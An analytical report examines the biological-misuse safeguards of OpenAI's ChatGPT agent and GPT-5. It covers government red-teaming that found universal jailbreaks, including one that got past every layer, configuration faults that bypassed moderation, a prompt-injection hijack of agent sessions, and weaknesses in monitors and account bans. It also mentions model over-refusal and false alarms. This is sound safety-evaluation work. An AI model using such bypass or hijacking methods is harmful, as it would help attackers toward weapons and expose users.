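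Some of the engineering work dealt with configuration faults, which allowed harmful content to enter or leave the product without triggering moderation. Training the moderation system to detect harmful content better would not fix such a fault, because the system never checks the content. Engineers have to close the unmoderated route or add moderation to it.

Testers are unlikely to find such a fault by examining a filter on its own. OpenAI measured the topical classifier on a sample resembling real traffic and reported that it caught 96% of the biology content. That figure counts only content that reaches the classifier. An attacker who knew of an unguarded route would send everything through it, so the classifier would catch nothing. OpenAI wrote that end-to-end testing, in which testers examine the whole product, was especially useful.

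These faults appear to conflict with the agent's system card, where OpenAI wrote that its system-level protections covered "100% of Agent production traffic". The claim could still be true if UK AISI found the faults in prototypes and OpenAI corrected them before launch, but it was wrong for a while if any of them reached the live product. OpenAI did not specify which versions had the faults.

OpenAI acknowledged one similar gap in the agent at launch. Disallowed information might appear briefly outside the final answer, for example in a summary of the model's reasoning, even when the system blocked the answer itself. OpenAI thought these fragments were unlikely to be detailed enough to cause harm. It left this risk out of the corresponding list for GPT-5 without explaining why. It may have fixed the problem, or the problem may not have applied to GPT-5.

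OpenAI's phrase "policy enforcement implementation fixes" is less clear. It probably covers repairs to software that failed to act when a filter correctly recognized forbidden content. Programmers could make such repairs without retraining anything. The phrase could also refer to account bans, although UK AISI worked with bans switched off and so was less likely to find faults there.

Training a classifier takes more work. Developers typically collect examples it got wrong, label them correctly and train it on them. Then they check that it has improved without getting worse at something else, because a classifier can learn the wrong pattern. For example, if several jailbreaks mentioned sourdough, a badly trained classifier might learn to block any mention of sourdough, which would stop those jailbreaks but also block harmless questions about baking.

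OpenAI's filters already raised many false alarms. On the company's difficult test set, about 35% of what the reasoning monitor flagged was allowed content. About 26% of what the topical classifier flagged as biology was something else. The classifier's mistakes affect users less because it only passes content on for closer inspection, while a false alarm from the monitor can keep a scientist from getting a legitimate answer. Each round of training to catch more attacks could increase false alarms.

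OpenAI did not mention retraining the ChatGPT agent or GPT-5 models among its repairs. Its procedure for flaws found after launch allows retraining, but changing a large model is expensive and may alter its behavior elsewhere. The company may have preferred to rely on the monitor for jailbreaks that got past only the model's refusals. That would be reasonable as long as the monitor caught them, but the full bypass got past the monitor too.

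### Old jailbreaks as a test set

OpenAI collected universal jailbreaks from UK AISI that had worked against the monitoring system, then used the set both to improve the monitoring and to measure the improvement. Software engineers similarly follow a bug fix with a permanent test that will fail if the bug returns. For safeguards, this helps prevent a later update from making an old jailbreak work again.

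Before launching ChatGPT agent, OpenAI tested its reasoning monitor on jailbreaks that had fooled an earlier version and on cases at the border between high-risk and low-risk biology. Biology experts labeled each example and checked their judgments against one another. The monitor caught 83.8% of the examples it should have flagged.

This result probably understates how well the monitor does on ordinary traffic, because OpenAI chose the examples for their difficulty. But the company did not give separate scores for the old jailbreaks and the borderline cases. The result is reassuring if the monitor missed only borderline cases, but much less so if some of the old jailbreaks still worked against it.

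OpenAI wrote of "improving and measuring" its monitoring against UK AISI's jailbreaks, which leaves open whether it kept any of them out of training. A developer that trains and tests a filter on the same jailbreaks can easily overestimate how well the filter will block new ones.

With seven attacks, OpenAI could have trained the monitor on six, tested it on the seventh, and repeated this with each attack left out in turn. The average score would estimate how well the monitor handles attacks it has never seen, as it must after launch. Even this estimate would be too optimistic if the seven attacks were closely related, because training on six would prepare the monitor for the seventh. In that case, the developer should leave out a whole group of related attacks at a time.

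### Patching one attack and leaving its relatives

A patch for a jailbreak can block the exact attack that testers reported but leave similar attacks working. In the same way, a shop that blocks a forged banknote by its serial number can still be fooled by forgeries with other numbers. Checking the watermark instead can stop the whole batch.

Anthropic made a broader repair, restructuring its safeguards to address what it called the "underlying vulnerability class". OpenAI did not describe its repairs in enough detail for outsiders to judge how general they were. However, it used a set of jailbreaks to strengthen the monitoring, which suggests that it wanted to do more than patch them one at a time.

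A blocked attack can also be a good starting point for the next one. If a patch has only weakened the blocked attack, an automated system like the one the institutes used on Anthropic's classifiers may soon make it effective again.

Narrow patches are still useful because a company can often apply one quickly, while a broad repair takes longer and may block more legitimate biology requests. It makes sense to block the reported attack first and then work on the weakness that allowed it. The risk is that the company stops after the patch because the reported attack no longer works.

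Some evidence suggests that related attacks survive patching, though it concerns cybersecurity and a later model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported that UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round of testing so far, often within hours. OpenAI worked to reproduce and mitigate these jailbreaks, but UK AISI expected further red-teaming to find similar ones.

The biological tests of 2025 are consistent with this pattern but don't prove it. OpenAI reported in July that it had patched seven universal attacks, and in August that UK AISI had a jailbreak that evaded every layer. That jailbreak may have been related to the seven or entirely new. UK AISI's wider testing gives little reason to think that a company can make a system fully secure by patching it. UKTN's *AI safeguards 'improving' but still 'vulnerable', report finds* (2025) covered the institute's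 December report on AI trends, which found that safeguards had improved but that every system tested was still vulnerable to some kind of bypass.

Companies therefore have to keep fixing jailbreaks after launch, and they can only fix the ones they know about. UK AISI met regularly with OpenAI's engineers, but most researchers have no similar contact. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argued that companies can usually implement a fix once they learn of a jailbreak, but that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to tell them. Gleave runs FAR.AI, so he has experience reporting flaws to OpenAI. In July 2026, OpenAI turned its biology bug bounty into an ongoing private program and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). The program gives outside researchers a way to report jailbreaks, but only if OpenAI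 admits them.

### Patches that nobody has checked in public

A company that says it has patched a jailbreak may mean only that it changed the system, or it may also have repeated the attack and seen it fail. The best evidence that a patch works comes when the people who found the attack try to revive it on the public version, because they know the attack well and have no stake in the patch's success.

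OpenAI very likely repeated UK AISI's seven attacks after patching them, since it would have been careless not to, but it did not publish the results. UK AISI's own post on the collaboration contains no findings about individual fixes either, and refers readers to the companies' accounts. For the biological safeguards of 2025, the public has only OpenAI's statements that it had made seven patches and was working on an eighth. These statements may be accurate, but outsiders cannot check them.

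When UK AISI tested the cyber safeguards of GPT-5.5, its experts developed a universal jailbreak in six hours that worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the version it gave UK AISI had a configuration problem, so the institute could not verify that the final setup worked. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported the same account from the institute.

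OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.5's final launch configuration blocked all the verified high-severity jailbreaks from its external cyber campaigns, and it made a similar statement about its biological tests. For UK AISI's jailbreak, it reported only that it had made updates. The updates may have worked very well, but UK AISI, the team best placed to check, did not get to test them before OpenAI published the system card.

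SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) includes an outside test of the model's biological safeguards, done after its limited release. The test covered the safeguards in general rather than a particular fix.

The GPT-5.6 card gives a better account of a repair. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of processor time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, then tested the best one on CyberGym, a set of hacking tasks. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model succeeded on 83.0% of the tasks, compared with 83.6% without a jailbreak. With the safeguards on, the attack's success rate was 10.0% at first and 0% after further repairs.

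These figures show how dangerous the attack was, how much of it the safeguards stopped at first, and how much the fix added. But OpenAI ran the test itself, and the 0% applies only to that attack. Still, OpenAI could have published similar figures for the jailbreak that got past every layer of GPT-5's biological safeguards, and they would probably have helped attackers very little.

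## What CAISI tested, and its separate security test of ChatGPT agent

UK AISI found most, and probably all, of the biological jailbreaks that OpenAI reported from the government tests. CAISI also took part in those tests, but its best-documented work with OpenAI in 2025 was a test of whether an outsider could take over a user's ChatGPT agent session. OpenAI described both projects in its September post, which makes it easy to credit CAISI with biological findings it may not have made, or to mistake a security fix for evidence about the biological safeguards.

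### CAISI's part in the biological tests

According to the two system cards, CAISI tested the safeguards of both products and evaluated GPT-5's biological, chemical and cyber capabilities. OpenAI wrote in September that CAISI had been evaluating the company's models in these fields for more than a year. OpenAI did not attribute a specific biological finding to CAISI in either card.

UK AISI's results on capabilities are not public either. The published outside evidence on ChatGPT agent's biology capabilities comes from private groups. OpenAI reported that SecureBio gave the agent ten very hard questions that depend on searching the scientific literature. The agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. Experts from Signature Science, a company that does national security work in the life sciences, tested whether the model could help design new biological weapons. They found that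 it could pull together published research but gave no significant help beyond existing resources in designing new threats that were both feasible and dangerous. Outsiders cannot check whether the two governments' evaluations agreed with these results.

### What CAISI has published since

CAISI does not appear to have published anything about its biological tests of ChatGPT agent or GPT-5. NIST's list of CAISI news included no report on them as of June 2026. The model evaluations CAISI has released since the tests are mainly of Chinese systems, with American models for comparison.

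In autumn 2025, CAISI compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American models, including GPT-5, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. NIST reported that with a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, while the American models responded to 8%. TechRepublic's examples of these requests were about phishing and malware, not biology.

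CAISI came closer to a biological result in July 2026. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) tested several Chinese and American models on a private set of sensitive biological questions, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with the same safeguards that the public gets. GLM-5.2 fully answered more of the questions than the American models did, with or without a public jailbreak, and in more detail.

CAISI did not measure whether the answers were accurate, so a model that gave detailed but wrong answers would have scored badly. It also used jailbreaks already in circulation, so a good score gives little information about how well a model would resist a team like UK AISI's, which designed new attacks for the system it was testing.

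The office has published results from biological tests of American models before. In 2024, according to NIST, CAISI's predecessor and UK AISI jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in four areas, including biological capabilities. That December, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) released a joint technical report on OpenAI's o1.

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 and has published only a few of them, so its silence about the 2025 tests is weak evidence about their results.

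OpenAI's silence is more informative, because the company praised CAISI at length for its security findings and openly reported UK AISI's jailbreaks. It had little reason to hide a biological jailbreak that CAISI had found, so CAISI had most likely found nothing comparable by then. That may be because the safeguards withstood a serious attack, or because CAISI spent only a few days on them or concentrated on capabilities, where the results may be too sensitive to publish. CAISI's participation is therefore not an endorsement of the safeguards.

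CAISI's work still includes biology. Signature Science, which had tested ChatGPT agent for OpenAI, later announced an agreement that lets CAISI order up to $3 million of chemical and biological testing of models before release. NIST's web page for the renamed office, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still lists biosecurity and chemical weapons among the risks the office evaluates.

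### The security test of ChatGPT agent

In a biological jailbreak, the user is the attacker. In CAISI's security test, the user was the potential victim.

ChatGPT agent can act on websites where the user has logged in, so anyone who controls the agent may be able to act as the user there. An attacker can try to hijack the agent through prompt injection, which means placing instructions where the agent will read them and may follow them. For example, a web page listing flour prices might contain hidden instructions to forward the user's email.

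OpenAI wrote in the agent's system card that this risk could be greater than for earlier products, because the agent has access to more tools at once. In one test before launch, the model ignored irrelevant instructions on web pages 95% of the time when it used its visual browser. In another, it resisted 67% of attacks designed to make it fetch and leak sensitive data, while an earlier version of Operator, based on o3, had resisted 75%.

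Those figures are for the model alone. OpenAI also added filters, restricted the terminal's network access and switched off ChatGPT's memory. The agent had to ask for confirmation before certain actions, and on sensitive sites it paused if the user stopped watching. Several cybersecurity organizations tested the product for prompt injection before launch, but OpenAI withheld the details to avoid helping attackers.

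In July 2025, after early access to ChatGPT agent, CAISI's team attacked the released product. CAISI already had experience with this kind of attack. NIST had published research that January on agent hijacking, including new attacks that the American and British institutes developed together.

CAISI found two previously unknown vulnerabilities in ChatGPT agent. Under certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have used them to get past OpenAI's protections, remotely control the computer systems the agent could reach during the session, and impersonate the user on other websites where the user had logged in. CAISI built a proof-of-concept attack that succeeded about half the time. The team used ChatGPT agent itself to help look for the flaws.

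A 50% success rate is high for this kind of attack because an attacker can target many people and needs only some attempts to work. The attacker may also be able to try the same person again. If each attempt has an independent 50% chance of working, three attempts give an 87.5% chance of at least one success. But if the attack always works on some users' setups and never on others, repeating it on the same person won't help. OpenAI did not publish the number of trials or explain why half of them failed.

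CAISI reported the attacks immediately, and OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities within one business day. Because CAISI was attacking the released product, real attackers could probably have exploited the same vulnerabilities for some time, perhaps since the launch on 17 July. OpenAI did not report whether anyone else had found or used them.

### Who underestimated the flaws

According to OpenAI, CAISI at first thought the product's security measures made the vulnerabilities useless to attackers. After further analysis, the team found a way around those measures.

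CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* attributed the same belief to OpenAI's engineers. In OpenAI's version, the government researchers doubted their own discovery but kept working on it. CyberScoop's version is less flattering to OpenAI, because it implies that the company's staff dismissed two real vulnerabilities until the researchers proved them wrong.

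OpenAI's version is probably right. The company has an interest in how it appears, but CyberScoop based its account on OpenAI's post and did not cite another source for this detail. The article is also imprecise about UK AISI's work, which it describes as preventing instructions for bombs and for chemical and biological weapons, whereas OpenAI mentioned only biological misuse. CAISI could settle the question, but NIST did not discuss the vulnerabilities individually in its September statement.

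### Why a software flaw can be closed in a day

OpenAI took no more than a day to fix the two vulnerabilities CAISI found, but it was still patching a biological jailbreak after about three months of work with UK AISI. The flaws were of different kinds, which explains much of the difference in time.

A bakery's website might check that customers have logged in before showing their order page, but not before showing the printable version. Anyone with the right link could then read a stranger's order. Once the programmer finds the mistake, she can add the missing check and confirm that the link no longer works. Attackers can't get around the fix by rewording their request, because every request for the page now has to pass the check.

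A jailbreak rarely comes from a single mistake that a programmer can correct. In *Agent Security RFI*, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, says that developers can trace a conventional program's behavior to specific lines of code, while an AI agent's behavior depends on billions of interacting parameters. Neither defenders nor attackers can see exactly where the boundary lies between what an agent will and won't do. Training can move the boundary, but developers cannot inspect the result to make sure that no gaps remain, so they may block one jailbreak and miss others in the same class.

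Confirming that a repair has worked is also harder, because a model can respond differently to the same input. If a patched jailbreak still works 1% of the time, a developer who tries it 20 times has about an 82% chance (0.99^20) of seeing it fail every time, and might wrongly conclude that the patch is complete. An attacker who tries it a few hundred times would probably succeed, unless the company bans them first.

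The difference isn't absolute. Some software flaws take months to fix because they are part of a product's basic design. UK AISI also found configuration faults that let content bypass moderation, and engineers may be able to fix those as easily as the bakery's programmer fixed hers.

CAISI's attack involved both kinds of weakness, combining conventional software flaws with agent hijacking. OpenAI did not specify what it changed. Fixing the software flaws would have been enough to stop the attack, because every part had to work. OpenAI may also have updated its filters, which it says it can do rapidly when it learns of a new prompt injection. It probably did not make the model itself much harder to hijack within a day. In that case, an attacker who found another software flaw might be able to combine it with a similar hijacking.

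### Comparing the two institutes' results

| | CAISI's security test | UK AISI's biological tests |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | An outsider | The user |
| Potential victims | Users of ChatGPT agent | Anyone a biological weapon might harm |
| What the testers attacked | The released ChatGPT agent | Prototype safeguards, and the safeguards of both products |
| Reported findings | Two vulnerabilities and an attack that worked about half the time | More than a dozen vulnerability reports, with universal jailbreaks among them |
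| Repair | Within one business day | In rounds from May to August |
| Main uncertainty after repair | Whether the agent has other software flaws and is still easy to hijack | Whether similar jailbreaks still work |

The quality of the two institutes' work cannot be compared by the number of findings, because two software vulnerabilities may take more or less skill to find than a dozen jailbreaks. The repair times are also poor evidence that OpenAI took security more seriously than biology, since a company that cared equally about both would usually fix a software flaw sooner. The quick software repair in July does not make it more likely that OpenAI had fully fixed the biological jailbreaks.

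The security flaws could still have weakened OpenAI's enforcement against accounts that ask forbidden biological questions. OpenAI's biological threat model listed agent hijacking and account takeover among the weaknesses that an attacker might exploit. Someone who controlled another person's session might use it to ask such questions, and OpenAI might then ban the victim instead of the attacker. The filters would still check the answers, so CAISI's attack was not a biological jailbreak. OpenAI did not report that either institute tested the use of a hijacked session to ask forbidden biological questions.

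### How NIST described the work

NIST published its own short statement on 25 September, 13 days after OpenAI's post. It said that President Trump had tasked CAISI, through America's AI Action Plan, with protecting the private sector from "AI security risks, including malicious cyber actors". It described CAISI's staff as experts in machine learning and cybersecurity who protect American AI innovations. It added that CAISI had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to identify "security issues" in their systems. NIST did not mention biology, weapons or jailbreaks.

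The White House published the plan on 23 July 2025, more than two months after UK AISI began its biological tests. NIST said CAISI had been helping developers with security for the past year, so the plan gave a new justification for existing work.

The ChatGPT agent test fits this justification well, because CAISI helped an American company protect its product and customers from hackers. The biological safeguards fit less well, since they protect the public from some of the company's own users. NIST may have counted them among the "security issues" anyway, using "security" in the same broad sense as Britain's AI Security Institute. But a reader who saw only NIST's statement would probably think all the work concerned cyberattacks.

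The plan alone does not explain why NIST left out biology. Signature Science linked its chemical and biological testing for CAISI to the same plan, so NIST could have mentioned biology and still followed the president's instructions. NIST may have emphasized cybersecurity because CAISI had a clear success there.

NIST also described a larger role for CAISI than OpenAI did. It said the improvements the companies had described came from CAISI's research and evaluations, "completed in partnership with the UK AI Security Institute". OpenAI had credited the biological improvements to its work with UK AISI.

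The emphasis on security began before the plan. In an opinion piece published the day after Lutnick announced CAISI's new name, Carvao (2025) wrote that the change moved the emphasis from safety to secure innovation. That emphasis continued in March 2026, when a presentation by NIST (2026) listed CAISI's focus areas as the adoption of American AI at home and abroad, competition with China, secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. The list did not explicitly include biological misuse. These priorities may help explain why CAISI published its test of biological safeguards in a report on a Chinese model.

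## Judging whether the safeguards were strong enough

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm from a High-capability model. The company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that both products met this standard. It relied on an internal report, which the system cards summarize for the public.

### OpenAI's argument for release

OpenAI accepted that people might discover new universal jailbreaks in ChatGPT agent after launch, but gave three reasons for thinking the risk small enough. Universal jailbreaks would be hard to find. People looking for dangerous biological content might lose their accounts, and in extreme cases OpenAI might report them to the police. The company expected to hear about publicly discovered jailbreaks, partly through its bug bounty, and to fix them. It made almost the same argument for GPT-5 three weeks later.

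OpenAI expects an attacker to need the model for weeks or months. During that time, the attacker has to find a jailbreak or get one from somebody else, keep an account, and finish before OpenAI fixes the vulnerability. A weakness in one of these barriers may not matter much if the others hold.

However, a jailbreak could get past all of these measures if its discoverer keeps it secret. The discoverer wouldn't report it to the bounty program or post it on social media, and if the monitor doesn't detect it, using it may raise few flags. OpenAI also searches its own traffic for jailbreaks and might notice this one, but its argument for release covered only public discoveries.

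In September, OpenAI added that, in UK AISI's view, the safeguards had become substantially stronger during the collaboration. Near the end, the testers needed sophisticated techniques to build a universal attack on the full moderation system, and they set off many moderation flags while developing it. OpenAI took this to mean that monitoring would probably catch an attacker who did the same. OpenAI did not report that UK AISI thought the safeguards were strong enough for release, and the institute's founding paper had ruled out declaring any system safe.

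### What other testers found

Five tests by people outside government bear on the claim that universal jailbreaks are hard to find.

| Test | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Expert campaign on ChatGPT agent | 16 people with biosafety-relevant doctorates | 179 submissions, 16 of them above OpenAI's thresholds |
| FAR.AI on ChatGPT agent | 40 hours over two weeks | Three partial vulnerabilities |
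| API campaign on gpt-5-thinking | 19 people with biology doctorates, about 380 hours | 46 reports, 3 of them with specific, usable information |
| FAR.AI on gpt-5-thinking | 80 hours over one week | Several partial vulnerabilities, and a possible full bypass with poor answers |
| Gray Swan contest on gpt-5-thinking | 28,367 attempts | 277 high-quality jailbreak reports |

In the expert campaign, each participant chose a scoring guide that represented part of a route to a weapon, and tried to get the highest-scoring answers they could from ChatGPT agent. According to OpenAI, participants submitted 179 sets of conversations. They considered 110 unsafe, and the other 69 seemed safe to them but worth a look, including 25 in which the model was too cautious. Only 16 submissions exceeded OpenAI's thresholds, so at least 94 that participants considered unsafe did not. Participants may have been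 too strict, or may have reported minor breaches along with serious ones. Either way, the low number depends partly on where OpenAI set its thresholds, which it did not publish. The 16 make up 9% of submissions, but this doesn't measure how often attacks succeeded, because participants had little reason to submit their failures.

In the API campaign, about half the participants had experience attacking OpenAI's models and the rest were computational biologists. They shared their discoveries in a chat channel, so successful tricks could spread, as they might among real attackers. OpenAI calculated that the campaign took about 8.2 hours of work per report. It took about 127 hours per usable report, but there were only three of those, and a repeat of the campaign could easily have produced one or six.

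OpenAI judged that the reasoning monitor would have blocked all three. This is slightly puzzling because a prototype of the monitor was already running during the campaign. Perhaps the prototype missed the answers and a later version caught them, or perhaps it recorded violations without blocking them. In both cases, OpenAI was judging finished attacks, but an attacker who sees his answer disappear will change the attack and try again.

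The same problem affects the Gray Swan result. OpenAI reviewed ten examples from each of the six groups of jailbreaks. It found that the monitor would have blocked 58 of the 60 and that the graders had wrongly counted the other two as harmful. This is a good result for the monitor, but the sample is small. If the 58 harmful examples were a random sample, the true miss rate could be as high as 5%, and at that rate about 14 of the 277 would have got through.

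FAR.AI came closer to bypassing the safeguards than the contestants did. Besides the possible full bypass, it found a general-purpose technique that got past some of GPT-5's layers of safeguards and would have extracted some information. OpenAI expected that using this technique would trigger enforcement.

These tests support OpenAI's first reason reasonably well, at least for attackers with ordinary accounts and a few weeks to try. They are weaker evidence about someone who keeps trying for months. The September post mentions more than 5,000 hours of testing in three campaigns, but OpenAI published hours for only some of the red-teaming efforts in the table, and those hours add up to about 500.

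OpenAI also tested whether beginners could get useful help from ChatGPT agent with the safeguards on. It recruited contractors with STEM backgrounds outside biology and gave them two one-hour quizzes, one on producing abrin, a plant toxin, and one on producing anthrax. Each person took one quiz with the agent and the other with search engines and similar resources. On abrin, the average score was 50.5% with the agent and 44.7% without it. On anthrax, the averages were 36.9% and 37.8%.

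OpenAI designed the study to detect only a large effect and found none, so it could easily have missed a moderate one. Given the published margins of error, the agent's true effect on the abrin score could be anywhere from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 15. OpenAI nevertheless used the study to argue that users gain little by collecting harmless-looking information piece by piece. An hour-long quiz is a poor test of that kind of attack, which would unfold over many sessions.

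### Why the layer scores do not give the risk

OpenAI published a separate score for each layer of ChatGPT agent's safeguards. On difficult prompts from red-teamers with biosafety-relevant doctorates, the model failed to respond safely 12.1% of the time. On another difficult test set, the reasoning monitor missed 16.2% of the content it should have flagged. If these rates applied to the same prompts and the layers failed independently, 1,000 difficult prompts would lead to 121 unsafe answers, and the monitor would miss about 20 of them, or 2% of the total. The topical classifier also misses 4% of biology content, which never reaches the monitor, and this would raise the number of unsafe answers that get through to about 24.

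This is not an estimate of how often ChatGPT agent gave dangerous answers, because that would require the monitor's miss rate on the 121 unsafe answers. OpenAI measured the miss rate on different material, jailbreaks that had got past an earlier monitor and borderline biology. The monitor might catch all 121 answers if they were blatant, or miss nearly all of them if the trick that got the model to answer also disguised what it wrote. Based on the published scores alone, the combined failure rate on these prompts could be anywhere from 0% to about 12%.

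The prompts are also much more dangerous than most people's questions. A second set resembled real traffic but consisted mainly of dual-use and weaponization questions, and even there training failed only 3.1% of the time.

More seriously, an average doesn't show how the failures are distributed. Suppose that 2% of attempts get past every layer, and an attacker needs 30 answers. If attempts succeed independently, he needs about 50 per answer, or 1,500 in total. But suppose that one prompting style in 50 works on every question and the others never work. He then needs about 50 attempts to find it and 29 more to collect the remaining answers, fewer than 80 in total. Both systems would score 2% in a test, but the second is far easier to exploit.

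The second kind of system is possible because a single universal jailbreak can defeat several layers at once. For someone using the full bypass that UK AISI found in GPT-5, the training and the monitor presumably both had failure rates close to 100%, so the product of those rates was also close to 100%.

The same multiplication for GPT-5 gives about 1.3%, because gpt-5-thinking's training failed on only 7.9% of the hard prompts. On the set resembling real traffic, it failed 4.3% of the time, slightly more often than ChatGPT agent's. But the monitor's figure is even less reliable here, because OpenAI reused the scores from July.

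A monitor's accuracy depends on the text it has to judge, and GPT-5's safe-completions training changes that text by encouraging partial answers. The monitor may therefore see more borderline content, which is harder to classify. A more capable model may also be able to process languages or codes that its monitor cannot. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, warned that attackers could use this difference to get past a weaker monitor.

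Red-teamers did attack GPT-5 with versions of the monitoring in place. OpenAI could also have collected GPT-5's answers to difficult prompts, had experts label them, and measured how many of the dangerous ones the monitor caught. That would have taken some work, but it would have provided the conditional failure rate missing from the multiplication.

### Would bans stop an attacker?

UK AISI tested with bans switched off, so OpenAI could only infer from the flags that a real attacker would have been banned. The flags could overstate or understate the chance of a ban. Testers who could not be banned had little reason to avoid flags, so a careful attacker might set off far fewer. But UK AISI could also read the monitor's reasoning, and an attacker without that help would probably need more attempts.

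*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes a way to test bans without constantly interrupting the red team. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Three of the paper's authors worked at UK AISI, and the paper appeared in May 2025, the month the institute began testing OpenAI's biological safeguards.

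In their method, the developer leaves the testers' accounts open but tells them whenever it would have banned an account, and adds a penalty to the time they have spent, so they still try to avoid being flagged. A separate red team measures how long it takes to get a new account after a ban, which determines the size of the penalty. Experts then adjust the result for methods the team cannot legally try, such as using stolen identities.

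How much bans slow an attacker depends heavily on how hard it is to open a new account. Suppose that developing a jailbreak sets off 300 flags and OpenAI bans an account after ten, so the attacker needs 30 accounts. If each takes ten minutes to open, bans add only five hours to a project that lasts weeks, but if each requires a different verified identity, the attacker may well give up. OpenAI did not publish how many flags UK AISI set off or how many lead to a ban.

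OpenAI tries to recognize banned users who return, but at least one got through. In February 2026, a person whose ChatGPT account OpenAI had shut down killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI wrote to a Canadian minister that the attacker had used a second account despite its system for detecting repeat violators. It discovered this account only after police named the attacker, according to WTOP's *OpenAI says Canada mass shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026). This case involved violence, and OpenAI may watch more closely for biological threats. One case also isn't enough to estimate how often banned users return.

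In November 2026, the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026) that OpenAI had begun limiting how many paid accounts can share a device or payment card. This probably makes it harder to replace a banned account, though the limits seem more likely to be aimed at people who resell access than at biological attackers.

Bans are harder to apply through the API. OpenAI may require developers to supply identity or payment information, so a banned developer cannot always open a new account easily. But an app may send OpenAI requests from thousands of people. The developer can use the safety_identifier field to let OpenAI block a single user, but that user may be able to return by opening a new account with the app, unless the app's sign-up process prevents it.

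Some API customers also have agreements that prevent OpenAI from keeping the model's output. OpenAI still screens this output for dangerous biology and can act on what it finds. But its reviewers presumably have less past output to examine when suspicion builds over the weeks or months that the threat model assumes.

The best direct evidence for enforcement is the two-day trial on ChatGPT agent, in which reviewers banned every active red-teamer. This shows that the process can find people who ask many dangerous questions in a short time, and that staff will act on the findings. OpenAI did not report how many red-teamers were active. Even if all 16 participants in the expert campaign were active, catching all of them would be consistent with missing up to about 17% of such people in the long run.

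The trial also involved only red-teamers, so it could not show how well reviewers pick out a few attackers among many innocent scientists, or how many scientists they would ban by mistake. OpenAI does not report how long the bans took or whether anyone tried to return after being banned.

Even perfect enforcement against people who develop jailbreaks would not cover the people they share them with. Someone who receives a finished jailbreak that gets past the monitor can skip the development stage, which sets off most of the flags. OpenAI's separate scans of conversations might still catch that person, but UK AISI's experience of developing attacks provides little evidence about whether they would.

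### How hard is the next jailbreak to find?

Each repair changes the system that the testers measured. After OpenAI patched the seven universal attacks on ChatGPT agent, nobody could tell from that number how long an eighth would take to find. Another round of testing of the same length might have found seven more.

The best argument that the safeguards were strong is that UK AISI kept attacking the system after repairs and found the work getting harder. If each flaw takes much longer to find than the last, the next one will probably take a long time too. UK AISI judged that late attacks required sophisticated techniques and triggered many flags, which supports this argument. The evidence would be much stronger with numbers, such as the hours and flags that each successive attack required.

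Clymer and colleagues avoid much of the problem by making repairs part of the test. In their example, the developer patches the safeguards after every three answers a tester obtains, or every 24 hours. The tester keeps losing jailbreaks and has to find new ones, so the result measures how much effort it takes to keep getting answers despite the patches. The red team also keeps looking for jailbreaks after release.

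UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* does quantify the effort required, comparing two leading systems released six months apart. An expert red-teamer needed 10 minutes to find and apply a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the first system and more than seven hours on the second, roughly 40 times as long. The first attack used a publicly known weakness, while the second required a new jailbreak. UK AISI expected a novice to need far longer to develop a similar one.

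The institute did not name the two systems, so the seven-hour figure may not describe an OpenAI system. A 40-fold improvement in six months is large, but an expert could still jailbreak the stronger system in about one working day. As of late November 2026, UK AISI had not listed a newer edition, so these seem to be its latest figures on biological jailbreaks.

In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a member of the UK AISI team that worked on ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, called attack time a "pretty rough metric". It depends on who is attacking and what they already know. The expert who needed 10 minutes had a ready-made attack, and without it the same system would have looked stronger. If FAR.AI alone had tested GPT-5's safeguards, they would have looked much harder to beat than they did in UK AISI's work.

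Attack time also varies with the subject. Davies's team took about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological requests but about ten minutes for other harmful requests. This suggests that companies have focused their efforts on biology, and Davies attributed the improvement mainly to such investment. In a contest that UK AISI ran with Gray Swan, differences in general capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack. OpenAI therefore could not assume that GPT-5 would be safer just because it was more capable.

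Davies expected attacks to become more complex as safeguards get stronger. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If computers do more of the searching, the hours an expert spends could become a poor measure of how hard an attack is, and the number of attempts and flags may be more informative.

A longer attack time does not necessarily mean less danger either. UK AISI counts an attack as successful when the model complies with harmful requests at a high rate. Its comparison did not measure whether the answers were accurate or whether a novice could use them.

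### Setting a standard in advance

Measurements like these help with a release decision only if the developer knows what result it needs. UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025, recommended that developers first state what their safeguards must achieve and against whom. They should then describe the safeguards, gather evidence, plan regular reassessments, and explain why all this is sufficient. OpenAI's system cards follow much of this pattern. But "sufficiently minimize" is too vague for a test result to contradict, and OpenAI did not publish how many hours, flags or successful attacks would have been unacceptable.

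UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, a summary of the safety case, is about what developers should measure and where they should set the threshold for a given level of risk. The full safety case addresses both questions by converting the time an attacker spends evading safeguards into an estimate of expected harm.

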